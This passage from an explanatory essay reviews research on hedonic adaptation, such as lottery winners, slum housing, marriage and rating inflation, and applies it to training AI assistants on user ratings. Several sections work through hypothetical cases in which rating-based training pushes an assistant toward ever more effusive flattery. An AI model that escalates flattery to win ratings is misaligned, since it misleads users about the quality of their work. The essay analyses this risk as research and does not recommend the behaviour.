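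The gain in life satisfaction did not fade over the years the survey covered. Among people who had won at least 11 years earlier, it was 0.058 standard deviations per $100,000, if anything larger than in the whole sample. Satisfaction with finances did decline with time since the win. Lindqvist and colleagues warn that the year of a win was not random, so early and late winners may differ in other ways. They also surveyed nobody within five years of a win, so they would have missed any initial joy that mostly faded by the third year.

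The winners stayed more satisfied partly because they kept the money. According to Swedish records, they cut their working hours only a little, spent their winnings gradually and often put a good share into safe investments. When the researchers controlled for satisfaction with finances, the effect on life satisfaction shrank by 73 percent. They found no clear effect on how satisfied people were with their health, friends, relatives, homes or neighborhoods. So the winners seem to have felt better about their lives mainly because they worried less about money, or at least judged themselves well off.

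The Swedish results contradict the usual retelling of the Illinois study, but the two studies' estimates for happiness are close. Lindqvist and colleagues converted the Illinois figures to the same units and got a gain of 0.014 standard deviations per $100,000, compared with 0.016 in their own study. The Illinois winners had received $1.18 million on average, in 2011 dollars. If the Swedish estimate applied to prizes of that size, the winners should have been about 0.19 standard deviations happier than the controls. Brickman and his colleagues would have needed more than 400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference. They also asked about happiness rather than life satisfaction. In Sweden, money barely affected happiness, and the gain in life satisfaction was more than twice as large.

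Small samples can also lead studies to exaggerate an effect. Several lottery studies published between 2005 and 2015 reported much larger benefits for mental health than the Swedish study did, but their estimates were at least seven times less precise. When estimates are that imprecise, only very large ones are statistically significant. If the true effect is no bigger than the largest effect consistent with the Swedish data, significant results in those studies would exaggerate it at least fivefold on average.

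### New houses for slum dwellers

Most of the Swedish winners were living comfortably before they won. Frederick and Loewenstein thought people might not adapt to improvements in basic necessities, in which case a gain should last longer for the very poor. Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga tested this in *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018) among slum dwellers in El Salvador, Mexico and Uruguay. Many of the families had dirt floors and walls of cardboard, tin or plastic.

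The charity Techo builds simple houses for such families. Each house measures 18 square meters and has a tin roof, solid walls and a floor raised off the ground to keep out damp and floods. It has no kitchen, bathroom or plumbing. It costs less than $1,000, and the family pays a tenth of that. Techo could not build for everyone, so it held a lottery among 2,373 eligible families in 74 settlements. More than half were offered a house, and about 87 percent of those accepted.

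Techo built the houses in two phases, but the researchers did each country's follow-up survey all at once. By then some families had been in their houses for about 16 months on average and others about 24. The working paper, Galiani, Gertler and Undurraga (2015), gives the share of people who were satisfied or very satisfied with various things. The gains are the percentage-point differences between families who were offered a house and those who were not.

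| Satisfied with | Families not offered a house | Gain at 16 months | Gain at 24 months | Share of gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of life | 53% | 20 | 8 | 60% |
| Floor | 37% | 20 | 15 | 25% |
| Walls | 30% | 29 | 13 | 55% |
| Roof | 32% | 29 | 17 | 41% |
| Protection from rain | 29% | 25 | 13 | 48% |

So even very poor people adapted to better housing, but not completely. At 24 months the families with new houses were still more satisfied on every measure. The drop in satisfaction with the floor was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

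People have started to retell this experiment inaccurately too. Schimmack writes that the families stayed more satisfied with their houses, while the gain in satisfaction with life faded completely within about 28 months. But satisfaction with the walls faded almost as fast as satisfaction with life. Galiani and colleagues forecast the 28 months using a mathematical model, and the surveys ended before then.

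Such a forecast is hard to make from two points in time, because very different curves fit them equally well. The gain in life satisfaction fell from 20 points to 8 in eight months, or 1.5 points a month. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero at about 29 months, close to the model's answer. If families instead lost 60 percent of the remaining gain every eight months, they would still have about 3 points at 32 months and 1 point at 40. The gain could also have leveled off at 8 points and stayed there for decades.

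Houses were assigned to families at random, but how long families had lived in them by the time of the survey was not random. The 16-month and 24-month figures come from different families in different settlements. This is probably not a serious flaw, since the two sets of settlements had been very similar in satisfaction, income and schooling before the building began. The wording of the question about quality of life is a bigger concern. According to an appendix to the working paper, the question was about the family's life "in that house", so people may have been thinking about their housing when they answered. A question about life as a whole might have shown a smaller initial gain.

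People might also have grown less satisfied because the houses were deteriorating. Galiani and colleagues conclude from interviewers' records of what the rooms were made of that the houses had not got worse. This is convincing for the roofs and floors, but the improvement in wall quality was 20 points in the newer houses and 14 in the older ones, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Deterioration of the walls may therefore explain a little of the lost satisfaction with them.

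Even after the fading, the house was very good value for money. The remaining gain in satisfaction with quality of life was about 0.25 standard deviations. In these slums, people whose incomes differed by $125 a month differed by about that much in satisfaction, and the average income was only $55 a month per person. At the Swedish rate, someone would have to win nearly $700,000 to gain as much life satisfaction. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the delays were different. But it shows that the percentage of a gain that has faded is misleading on its own, because a family that loses half of a very large benefit can still be far better off than one that keeps all of a small benefit.

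German data on housing show a slightly different pattern. Schimmack describes a study in which he and a colleague used yearly surveys to follow people from five years before a move to five years after it. People grew less satisfied with their homes before they moved, became more satisfied afterward and stayed above their starting point. Their satisfaction with life as a whole barely changed throughout. Schimmack suspects that people asked about their lives think of their relationships, work and health, and remember that they like their house only when someone asks about it.

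A gain in life satisfaction lasted for more than a decade among Swedish lottery winners, while most of the gain among families with new houses faded within two years. The Swedish gain may have faded just as quickly at first, before researchers began measuring it. Money may also have a more lasting effect because people can spend it on whatever they currently need, while a house gives the same shelter every year. Neither study can settle this, since Galiani and colleagues stopped at two years and Lindqvist and colleagues started five years after the win.

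### Marriage, widowhood, job loss and disability

Researchers cannot randomly assign people to marry or lose their jobs. The next best evidence comes from panel studies, which survey the same people every year and so record some of them before and after a major event. The most widely used is the German Socio-Economic Panel.

Marriage at first seems to fit the hedonic treadmill. In *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness*, Lucas, Clark and colleagues (2002) studied more than 24,000 people over 15 years and found that, on average, they reacted to changes in marital status and then drifted back toward their earlier level of satisfaction. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Study Reports on the State of Human Happiness* reports that people return to normal a couple of years after a wedding.

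But many German couples live together for years before they marry, so their happiness in the years before the wedding already includes the benefit of having a partner. Schimmack cites a study by Zimmermann and Easterlin that separated living together from marriage. Single people became happier when they moved in with someone and happier still around the wedding, then fell back to the level they had reached while living together. This evidence suggests that people adapt to being newly married but continue to benefit from having a partner.

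Schimmack's own analysis of the German panel fits this. People who had a partner throughout an eight-year period averaged 7.27 for life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who had none averaged 6.70. People who began the period single and then found a partner scored as high as those who had one all along. These comparisons are still between people whose lives differed by choice or circumstance, and cheerful people may find it easier to attract a partner.

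Widowhood lowers life satisfaction much more than marriage raises it. Diener and colleagues report that widows and widowers in the German panel took about eight years to recover almost completely. They also found lasting drops in satisfaction among people who divorced or lost their jobs.

Later work on the same panel gave more support to the hedonic treadmill. In *Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (2008), Clark, Diener and colleagues used 20 waves of the survey and could not rule out complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. This does not show that people adapted completely, because the data may also have been compatible with a modest lasting effect. The one clear exception was unemployment among men, who adapted very little.

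People seem to adapt to a layoff but not to unemployment, probably because a layoff is a single event, after which many people find work, while unemployment continues. Schimmack concludes from a wider set of studies that people's satisfaction stays low for as long as they are out of work and largely recovers when they find a job. Adaptation-level theory predicts instead that someone who has got used to being unemployed should be delighted by an ordinary job and, for a while, happier than people who never lost theirs. Researchers have not found this temporary boost.

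Repetition can even make a loss hurt more. In *Does it Really Feel the Same?*, Luhmann and Eid (2009) found that life satisfaction generally fell further with repeated spells of unemployment, a pattern psychologists call sensitization. But people were more satisfied with life at their second divorce than at their first. Perhaps people learn that they can survive a divorce, while each new spell of unemployment uses up more of their savings and confidence, but we can't tell from the averages whether that is the reason.

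Panel studies of disability give the strongest evidence against complete adaptation. Lucas followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Diener and colleagues report that people officially certified as fully disabled ended up 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before, with very little recovery over time. That drop would move someone from the middle of the line of 100 people to about 12th from the bottom.

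Schimmack cautions that many of the people in these panels became disabled in old age, as part of a general decline in health. They may have been adapting to each loss while new ones followed, so their scores could have stayed steady despite a good deal of adaptation. A younger person who loses a leg in an accident and gets good care might recover far more.

Evidence from people born with a disability suggests that time alone does not bring full recovery. In a 2014 study by Bogart, which Schimmack cites, people who had mobility disabilities from birth were more satisfied with their lives than people who acquired them later. How long someone had been disabled mattered much less, although a simple theory of adaptation predicts that it would matter most. Schimmack's explanation is that people born with a disability form their idea of a good life around it, whereas someone who becomes disabled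 at 40 has to revise an idea formed before the disability, and may never fully do so.

### The revised set point

By the early 2000s the panel studies had made the original treadmill theory untenable, and Diener and colleagues proposed five revisions to it. One was that people's resting point, if they have one, is usually pleasant rather than neutral. In the World Values Survey, 80 percent of people described themselves as very or quite happy, and most people are above neutral even in groups as different as the Amish and the Maasai.

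Their second revision was that people have different set points, partly because of inherited temperament. Identical twins raised apart are much more alike in well-being than fraternal twins raised apart. These differences in set point help explain why life events often seem to matter little in surveys. A naturally gloomy person who marries happily may still be less content than a cheerful one who lives alone.

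The third was that one person can have several set points, because feelings and satisfaction do not all change together. As people age, they report fewer pleasant and fewer unpleasant emotions, so it is unclear whether they are becoming happier. In an eight-year Australian panel study, satisfaction with work and satisfaction with marriage tended to change in the same direction, but changes in one accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in changes in the other.

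The fourth and most controversial revision was that a set point can move. Over 17 years of the German panel, 24 percent of people had a significantly different level of satisfaction in the last five years than in the first five. For 9 percent, the shift was about two standard deviations or more. Diener and colleagues also point to lasting differences between countries. Around the year 2000, Canadians rated their satisfaction with life at 7.85 out of 10 on average, and Russians at 4.65. If people adapted fully to stable conditions, decades of wealth or poverty should not leave such a gap. This evidence is weaker than the panel data, because people in different countries may use the same scale differently.

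Finally, people do not all adapt in the same way, even to the same event. The average German was no more satisfied a few years after marrying than before, but few people followed the average. Those who reacted most positively to the wedding tended to stay above their old level for many years, while others ended up below it, and the two groups canceled out. Less satisfied people gained more from marriage, and they may have had fewer close friends and so more to gain from a spouse. Lucas and his colleagues had expected the happiest people to gain the most, because such people react strongly to good news in the laboratory.

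The revised theory, in which set points can move and can differ between people and even within one person, is much harder to refute than the claim that everyone returns to a neutral point. If someone's satisfaction returns to its old level after a divorce, that counts as adaptation, and if it doesn't, her set point has moved. Diener and colleagues admit that researchers cannot yet explain why people adapt to some events and not others. They mention a proposal by Daniel Kahneman and the economist Richard Thaler that people keep reacting to whatever keeps drawing their attention. That would fit the houses, which people stop noticing, and chronic unemployment, which comes to mind with every bill, but nobody had rigorously tested the proposal when Diener and colleagues wrote.

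More recent evidence has mostly added detail to this account. According to Luhmann and Intelisano, it is widely accepted that most people's happiness is stable but can change lastingly. *Navigating life's twists and turns* (2025) found that the more time had passed since a life event, the weaker the link between the event's characteristics and people's present well-being. We would expect this if people adapt, but the study compared people whose events had happened different lengths of time ago, so it did not observe anyone adapting.

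### Feelings fade sooner than judgments

Diener and colleagues left open whether moods adapt faster than considered judgments such as life satisfaction. *Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) addresses this question by combining 188 publications that followed 65,911 people over time. It covers four family events, including marriage and childbirth, and four work events, including losing a job and finding a new one.

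For most of these events, people's evaluations of their lives changed more than their feelings did, and more consistently across samples. Luhmann and colleagues also found that whether people generally consider an event good or bad does not predict its effect.

The Swedish lottery study shows the same contrast especially clearly, because the researchers asked the same people about both happiness and satisfaction. The two answers were closely correlated, at 0.86. Yet money raised satisfaction more than twice as much as it raised happiness, and chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. A developer therefore can't assume that a change will affect two ratings equally just because they are highly correlated.

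Similarly, if an assistant improves the applicant's letters, she might keep rating it as useful long after she has stopped feeling pleased with it, much as lottery winners stay satisfied with their finances without being noticeably more cheerful. This extrapolates from events much bigger than getting a better cover letter.

The housing experiment is a reason not to trust evaluations too much. The families gave considered opinions of their walls and roofs, yet about half of the gain in satisfaction disappeared within eight months, although the houses were mostly as sound as before. A family that no longer calls its walls satisfactory may have stopped appreciating them, or it may value them as much as ever but expect more of a wall before calling it satisfactory.

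## Fading feelings or changing scales

Rescaling is a change in what a person means by a given rating. A teacher who has marked essays for twenty years may give a C to an essay she would have given a B in her first year, even though she likes it just as much. The families in the new houses may likewise have rated their walls lower while liking them just as much. Nearly all the evidence on lotteries, marriages and job losses also consists of ratings, so rescaling could make people appear to have adapted when they had not.

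### From a feeling to a number

The reporting function is the relationship between how someone feels and the number she gives. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, use a simple version:

$$R = \frac{h - k}{d}$$

$R$ is the rating, and $h$ is the feeling, measured on the scale as the person first used it. At the start, $k = 0$ and $d = 1$, so $R$ and $h$ are equal. If $k$ rises to 2, the whole scale shifts, and she gives a zero when $h = 2$ and a ten only when $h = 12$. If $d$ rises to 1.25 instead, the scale stretches. She still gives a zero when $h = 0$, but a ten now requires $h = 12.5$.

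Suppose the job applicant rates a charming reply and a plain one on her first day, then rates both again a month later.

| | Charming reply | Plain reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Same feelings, scale shifted by 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both feelings 2 points lower, same scale | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Same feelings, scale stretched by a quarter | 6.4 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Both feelings a fifth weaker, same scale | 6.4 | 4 | 2.4 |

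A shifted scale produces the same ratings as an equal loss of pleasure from both replies, and a stretched scale produces the same ratings as desensitization. Collecting more ratings of the same kind would not show whether the feelings or the scale had changed.

Economists have argued over this problem in national data. In many countries, average life satisfaction has barely changed over decades of economic growth, although richer people are more satisfied than poorer people at any given time. This is called the Easterlin paradox. The economist Richard Easterlin attributed it to the treadmill: people's aspirations rise with their incomes, so they feel no better. On the rescaling view, people do feel better, but their higher aspirations lead them to grade their lives more harshly, so their ratings barely change. Prati and Senik think both may be happening.

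### Life events as a measuring rod

If someone stretches a rubber ruler, the same table will measure fewer marks. Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, applied this idea to happiness. If the scale has stretched and losing a job hurts as much as ever, it should lower people's ratings by fewer points than it used to.

Harrison used about 650,000 observations from the German panel from 1991 to 2022, and chose five events that clearly affected life satisfaction throughout that period: losing a job, separating, losing a partner to death, starting a relationship and moving in together. For each event, Harrison estimated the year-to-year change in people's satisfaction and expressed it as a share of the event's effect in 1991–1995. The average across the five events, with more weight on the precise estimates, fell by about 35 percent.

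If the events matter as much as before, each point on the scale now covers $1/0.65 \approx 1.5$ times as much happiness. The recent German average of about 7.4 would then be roughly 11.4 on the scale of the early 1990s, so people could be up to about 50 percent happier than their ratings suggest. But that would make the average German happier today than someone who was completely satisfied in 1991, which is hard to believe. The calculation also assumes that zero means the same as it did then. Harrison points out that if the scale had shifted down by about four points while it stretched, real happiness could still be around 7. The estimate also depends on who is included. When Harrison left out people who had already been through an event, the average effect fell by only about 20 percent, which would put today's Germans at 9.2 instead of 11.4.

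The fall in the average is probably not due to chance, because it is fairly steady and appears whether Harrison groups the years in threes, fives or tens. But if the reporting scale had stretched, all five effects should have shrunk, and only three did. The estimated effect of separation stayed the same, and that of a partner's death grew by 17 percent. Harrison replies that the bereavement figure is very imprecise. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of more than a third to a rise of 72 percent, so that effect may have shrunk as much as the average did.

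The events may also have come to matter less. Harrison tested several versions of this explanation. The shrinkage remained after adjusting for people's ages and for how common each event was in their region, and when counting only the first time an event happened to someone. Adjusting for income did not reduce it either, though richer people might suffer less from a job loss because they have savings. The income result also weakens the case for rescaling. On the usual account, people stretch the scale because rising living standards improve their idea of the best possible life, so adjusting for income should have removed much of the shrinkage.

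Harrison thinks the remaining alternatives, such as better access to counseling, are ad hoc, but this seems too quick. Moving in with a partner may be a more casual step than it was in 1991, and losing a job may hurt less for unrelated reasons. Two effects did not shrink, and separate explanations like these would account for that more easily than a general stretching of the scale does. The German data make some stretching plausible, but they are weak evidence about how much.

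### Remembered happiness

Prati and Senik tried to measure rescaling by asking people to rate their past on their current scale. In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best). In 1964, Americans rated their lives five years earlier at only 5.92. If they remembered correctly how they had felt, the same feeling was rated 6.58 in 1959 and 5.92 in 1964, so the scale had moved by 0.66 points.

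People may remember the past as worse than it was. To estimate this bias, Prati and Senik surveyed 1,647 Americans twice, two weeks apart, and in the second survey asked how satisfied they had been at the time of the first. The answers were 0.12 too low on average, and people's scales can hardly have changed in two weeks. Subtracting 0.12 from the 1964 gap leaves a movement of 0.54.

Prati and Senik linked such corrections from 1959 to 2008. They found that Americans' satisfaction roughly doubled if the scale only shifted, and rose about two and a half times, to 17.2 on the 1959 scale, if it only stretched. Small errors in each correction add up to a large one over 50 years. Prati and Senik also assume that people misjudge their happiness of five years ago by as much as their happiness of two weeks ago. They support this with a test in which Britons recalled their income about equally well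 after one year and after two, but income is easier to remember than a mood. They still found a clear rise in satisfaction when they assumed a bias five times as large.

Easterlin's own explanation of these memories is harder to rule out. He thought that people asked about the past remember what they had, such as a smaller house and an older car, rather than how they felt. They then judge how satisfied they would be with those things today. This would make them rate the past too low even if their scale had never changed.

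The method is most convincing in Ukraine, where people rated their lives about the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. Using Ukrainians' memories of 2018, Prati and Senik estimate that satisfaction actually fell by about two points. It is more plausible that Ukrainians lowered their idea of the best possible life than that the war left them as happy as before.

Another of their tests is less persuasive than it looks. In a British sample, the corrected changes in satisfaction correlated more strongly than the uncorrected ones (0.53 to 0.60 against 0.34) with people's statements about whether they felt better or worse than a year ago. But if the scale only shifts, the corrected change is today's rating minus the remembered one, plus a constant, so the test compares people's answers to nearly the same question.

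### Signs that rescaling is small

Researchers can also test for rescaling with vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people's lives. If someone rates the same description lower than she did a few years ago, her scale has probably changed. Harrison's review reports that vignette studies usually find modest rescaling, and that studies of memory suggest it affects around 10 percent of respondents. Prati and Senik themselves found earlier that people recalled their past happiness accurately, and took this as evidence against rescaling. Vignettes have their own weakness, since people may judge a stranger's life by a different standard than they use for their own.

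Scales may differ more between people than one person's scale changes over time. *Do Danes and Italians rate life satisfaction in the same way?* used vignettes with older people in ten European countries and found that differences in how they used the scale explained much of the variation in their ratings.

Rescaling can also be small on average but large for people whose lives have changed. In *Using memories to assess the intrapersonal comparability of wellbeing reports*, Kaiser (2021) found in British data that life events usually move people's standards in the same direction as their feelings, with particularly strong effects for unemployment and widowhood. A widow may report a recovery partly because she now expects less of life. If so, the panel studies overstate how well people adapt to such losses.

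### Higher ratings without more satisfaction

Standards can fall even when nothing bad has happened to the raters. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied an online marketplace where employers hire freelancers and rate them from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of perfect ratings rose from 33 to 85 percent.

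Filippas and colleagues compared stars with the wording of written reviews and estimate that lower standards, rather than better work by freelancers, caused more than half of the rise. Employers who described the work as "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. For ten months the site also asked employers for private feedback that it did not show to freelancers or other employers. On the same jobs, the private ratings fell while the public ones rose. Among employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the freelancer again, 28 percent publicly gave about four stars or more.

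They think employers inflate ratings mainly because they do not want to harm a freelancer's prospects. Once most people have five stars, four stars looks like a warning, so a kind employer gives five. When the site began publishing averages of the private ratings, without revealing who had given them, those ratings started rising too. People have less reason to spare a chatbot's feelings or career, so ratings of AI need not rise in the same way.

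### The same AI answers, judged later

The best evidence on AI indicates that users' standards rose. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one, declare a tie or click "both are bad". All the votes were on models whose versions never changed.

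For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17 percent over the whole period. It rose by 1.3 points a month even on easy English questions, and by 1.9 among people who kept voting for at least a month. Newcomers in 2024 were also harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023. The overall pattern looks very much like a hedonic treadmill. The models on the site improved so much that the average one from August 2024 would be expected to score 78 percent against the average one from May 2023, yet people rejected both answers about as often at the end as at the start.

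When voters did pick a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often in August as in January. If they had become desensitized, their choices would have moved toward an even split. They seem instead to have judged by a higher standard while remaining just as able to compare answers. Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether people demanded more of an answer or noticed more of its flaws. The voting records also lack the text of the questions, so the questions may have become harder in ways the researchers could not measure.

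Drifting standards can also make an AI system appear to improve. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists to rate research ideas from an AI system. They then tuned the system to those ratings and had the same scientists rate its new selection, typically about three weeks later. Both rounds included one unchanged idea written by a human. The scientists rated it 0.44 points higher out of 10 the second time, and once the researchers allowed for this drift, the system's apparent gains disappeared. The drift could have been due to chance, so the study is better evidence that such gains are fragile than that scientists become more generous.

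### What a training system can learn from the number

Suppose the applicant's rating of a warm opening falls from 8 to 6. If the developer trains on her ratings, warm openings will earn less reward whether she has stopped enjoying them or has only started rating more strictly, because the training uses only the numbers. If she has only become stricter, the assistant may drop something she likes as much as ever. If ratings became inflated instead, training would go on rewarding replies that please people less and less.

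Developers can detect a change in the judges by mixing unchanged old answers in with new ones. Chen and colleagues estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it from each model's results, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.4 points a month to 0.2. They warn against always removing the drift, since people's needs may really have grown. Even with fixed answers, developers can't tell whether feelings have faded or scales have changed. If the applicant rates last month's reply lower today, she must have changed, since the reply is the same, but she may enjoy it as much as before.

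## What adaptation does to a reward signal

If people stop enjoying an assistant's praise, training on their ratings could lead to stronger praise, different praise or less praise. A simple formula helps to work out when each would happen. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and it assumes that the job applicant never changes how she uses the rating scale. Suppose she rates an output of intensity $x$ as

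$$R = s\,(x - a) - k\,n$$

The intensity might be the warmth of a compliment. The rater's adaptation level is $a$, and her sensitivity $s$ is the number of points she gives per unit of warmth above that level. She has already had $n$ outputs of the same kind, each of which takes $k$ points off the rating. After each output, her adaptation level moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward that output's intensity, as in Frederick and Loewenstein's formula.

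A rising standard increases $a$, desensitization lowers $s$, and satiation comes from $k\,n$. Getting used to a level and tiring of repetition have separate terms because they are different processes. *Dynamical principles of habituation across substrates and scales* (2026) shows mathematically that a system can respond less and less to repeated pulses and still keep responding to a constant input. A system can also respond less and less to a constant input and still keep responding to repeated pulses.

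### Rising standards cancel out in comparisons

To see the effect of a rising standard alone, let $s = 1$, $k = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. In the first session the applicant's adaptation level is 0, so a compliment with a warmth of 5 gets a rating of 5. If the assistant repeats it, the rating falls to 4.5 in the second session and 1.7 in the eleventh. To hold the rating at 5, the assistant has to make each compliment warmer than the last by 0.5, so the thirtieth would need a warmth of 19.5.

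But training has no particular reason to hold a rating at 5. It favors the outputs that people rate above the alternatives, and a higher standard lowers all the ratings equally. In a pairwise comparison, the applicant judges both answers with the same adaptation level, so it drops out:

$$R_1 - R_2 = s\,(x_1 - a) - s\,(x_2 - a) = s\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On her first day, she rates compliments of warmth 6 and 5 as 6 and 5. Once her adaptation level reaches 4, she rates them 2 and 1. The warmer compliment leads by one point both times, so the Bradley–Terry model, the logistic formula behind most reward models, predicts that she will choose it 73 percent of the time on either day.

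*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train assistants on comparisons without a separate reward model. It also proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a question changes neither the predicted choices nor the assistant that ideal training would produce. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises developers, for this reason, not to read a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of how good an answer is. If a user became equally bored with everything an assistant writes, her comparisons would not show it.

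Someone who likes warmth will choose the warmer of two compliments every time. Training on such comparisons could therefore make an assistant more and more effusive even if nobody got used to its warmth. An increase in warmth from one version to the next is, on its own, weak evidence of a hedonic treadmill.

Single ratings can cause a problem that comparisons avoid, because a system may compare ratings given on different dates. Suppose the applicant rated a joke 4 on her first day, and her rating of the compliment has since fallen from 5 to 1.7. A system that learned from these records would switch to the joke, although she would rate it only 0.7 today. Something similar happened in the simulations by Dubey and colleagues, where subtracting the same aspiration from every reward made familiar squares look worse than untried ones.

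### Reactions that level off

The adaptation level cancels only if ratings rise in a straight line. People's reactions often level off instead, so that an extremely warm compliment pleases them barely more than a very warm one. Suppose the applicant's rating is $f(x - a)$, with

$$f(z) = 1 - e^{-z}$$

This curve rises steeply at first and never exceeds 1. The table shows how she would rate two compliments before and after getting used to a warmth of 2.

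| Adaptation level | Compliment of 3 | Compliment of 2 | Gap | Chance of choosing the warmer one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.950 | 0.865 | 0.085 | 52% |
| 2 | 0.632 | 0 | 0.632 | 65% |

A newcomer is delighted by both compliments and hardly cares which one she gets. Once she is used to the milder one, she notices the difference. The same effect made the prisoner want a larger cell more once he was used to a small one.

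This curve becomes unrealistic when both compliments fall below her adaptation level, because it keeps getting steeper there. *Does More Money Buy You More Happiness?* (Baucells and Sarin, 2007) uses a curve that flattens in both directions and counts a shortfall 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. With its parameters, the gap in felt value between the two compliments is 0.3 when her adaptation level is 0, 2.3 when it is 2.5, and 0.6 when it is 6. On this curve, the push toward warmer praise is strongest when her adaptation level lies between the two compliments, and it weakens once that level rises above both.

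A small push toward warmer praise may not matter if people would prefer it anyway, but it matters more when warmth has a drawback. Suppose each unit of warmth makes a compliment less believable and lowers its score by 0.3 points. On the first curve, a newcomer then prefers the compliment with a warmth of 2 to the one with a warmth of 3, because the extra warmth adds only 0.085 points before the 0.3-point deduction. Someone who is used to a warmth of 2 prefers the compliment with a warmth of 3.

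The warmth she likes best is the point where a little more would help as much as it hurts. On this curve, that point is always about 1.2 units above her adaptation level. If the assistant gives her the compliment she likes best in every session, her adaptation level rises by 0.12 each time, and so does the warmth she likes best. This escalation has no end, and adaptation causes all of it, because without adaptation the warmth she likes best would stay at 1.2.

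The warmth she likes best would stop rising if warmth had a drawback that grew with it. Suppose an extra unit of warmth subtracts 0.1 points at a warmth of 1, 0.2 at a warmth of 2, and so on. The warmth she likes best then starts at about 1.7 and levels off at 10, where the drawback of an extra unit subtracts as many points as the unit can ever add.

Clicks can have the same effect as a curve that levels off. Suppose the applicant's ratings do follow a straight line, but she presses thumbs-up whenever an output is worth more than 2 points to her. On her first day, compliments of 5 and 3 both get a thumbs-up. When her adaptation level reaches 2, the same compliments are worth 3 and 1, and only the warmer one gets the click. The clicks now favor warmer praise, although her preference between the two compliments has not changed. Return visits could work the same way, because she either returns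 or doesn't.

### Weaker feelings, weaker training

Desensitization makes comparisons less decisive. Halving $s$ cuts a lead of 2 points to 1. People still usually choose the better answer, but they do so 73 percent of the time instead of 88.

Training then has less effect. According to *Direct Preference Optimization*, ideal training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their rewards and $\beta$ sets how closely the assistant must stick to its original behavior. With $\beta = 1$, a lead of 2 multiplies the better answer's odds by 7.4, while a lead of 1 multiplies them by only 2.7. A developer who wanted the old 88 percent win rate back would need answers that differ twice as much, which might tempt them to produce more extreme ones, but ordinary training does not aim for a particular win rate.

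People may also become desensitized to one quality but not others. Suppose a gushing reply scores 2 points higher than a plainer one for warmth and 1.5 points lower for accuracy. A newcomer prefers the gushing reply by half a point and chooses it 62 percent of the time. If her sensitivity to warmth halves, she prefers the plainer reply by half a point and chooses the gushing one only 38 percent of the time. Desensitization would then push an assistant away from flattery and toward accuracy.

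### Tiring of one compliment

Satiation does not cancel in a comparison, because the applicant may have seen one kind of output many times and the other never. Suppose she compares a familiar compliment worth 8 with a new joke worth 6, with $k = 0.5$ and $s = 1$. The compliment loses half a point with each exposure, so the two are tied after four exposures and the compliment trails after five. After eight, she chooses the joke 88 percent of the time.

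A drop of half a point per exposure is plausible. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment in which people's enjoyment of paintings fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale over three 15-second viewing intervals. That is roughly half a point per viewing on a ten-point scale. Those viewings were very short, though, and in another experiment the paper cites, students' happiness with a sticker on an everyday object fell by only 4.5 points over three days.

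The formula overstates satiation because it never lets the applicant recover. If nothing she had seen could become enjoyable again, an assistant would need an endless supply of new jokes. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Leqi, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) gives each item a satiation level that rises when a recommender recommends it and decays while it is not being recommended. The paper proves that if all the items are equally good and wear out equally fast, a recommender gets the highest total by always picking whatever the person would enjoy most now, which makes it cycle through the items in a fixed order.

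Rotating among a few items can recover most of the rating lost to repetition. Suppose every opening gets a rating of 8 when fresh, each use adds one unit of satiation, half of the total satiation wears off before the next session, and each remaining unit lowers the rating by 3 points. An assistant that always uses the same opening eventually gets ratings of 5. Alternating between two openings raises the ratings to 7, and rotating among three raises them to about 7.6. *A Taste for Variety* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a person who enjoys an action less the more often she takes it. If she values earlier enjoyment more than later enjoyment, a repeating cycle is best.

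When some items are better than others, picking the current favorite is no longer always best. Suppose one opening is rated 5.9 when fresh and a plainer one 5, and each unit of satiation lowers the rating by one point. If the assistant uses the better opening in all four sessions, it gets a higher rating each time than the plainer one would, and the ratings total 21.5. But if the assistant uses the plainer opening in the third session, the total rises to 21.8, because the better one has time to recover before the fourth. Holding back a compliment can therefore raise the total rating even if nothing else pleases the applicant as much today.

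People can also have too much novelty. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) used records of movie ratings and music listening to estimate when showing people more unfamiliar items stopped helping. That point varied a good deal between users. People with short histories tended to reach it early, while those with longer ones tolerated more novelty. This may be because long-term users had grown tired of the familiar items, or because adventurous people stay longer.

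A reward model usually receives only the question and the answer, with no record of how often the user has already read a stock phrase such as "thoughtful and unusually clear". It therefore can't learn that a particular user is tired of the phrase, though it can learn that readers in general are, if enough of them have used the same assistant. Each round of training might then replace one stock phrase with another, until people tired of that one too.

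### Counting future ratings

So far, the assistant has optimized only for the applicant's rating today. An assistant that also optimizes for her future ratings has an incentive to be less warm now, because a compliment today raises the standard by which she judges later ones.

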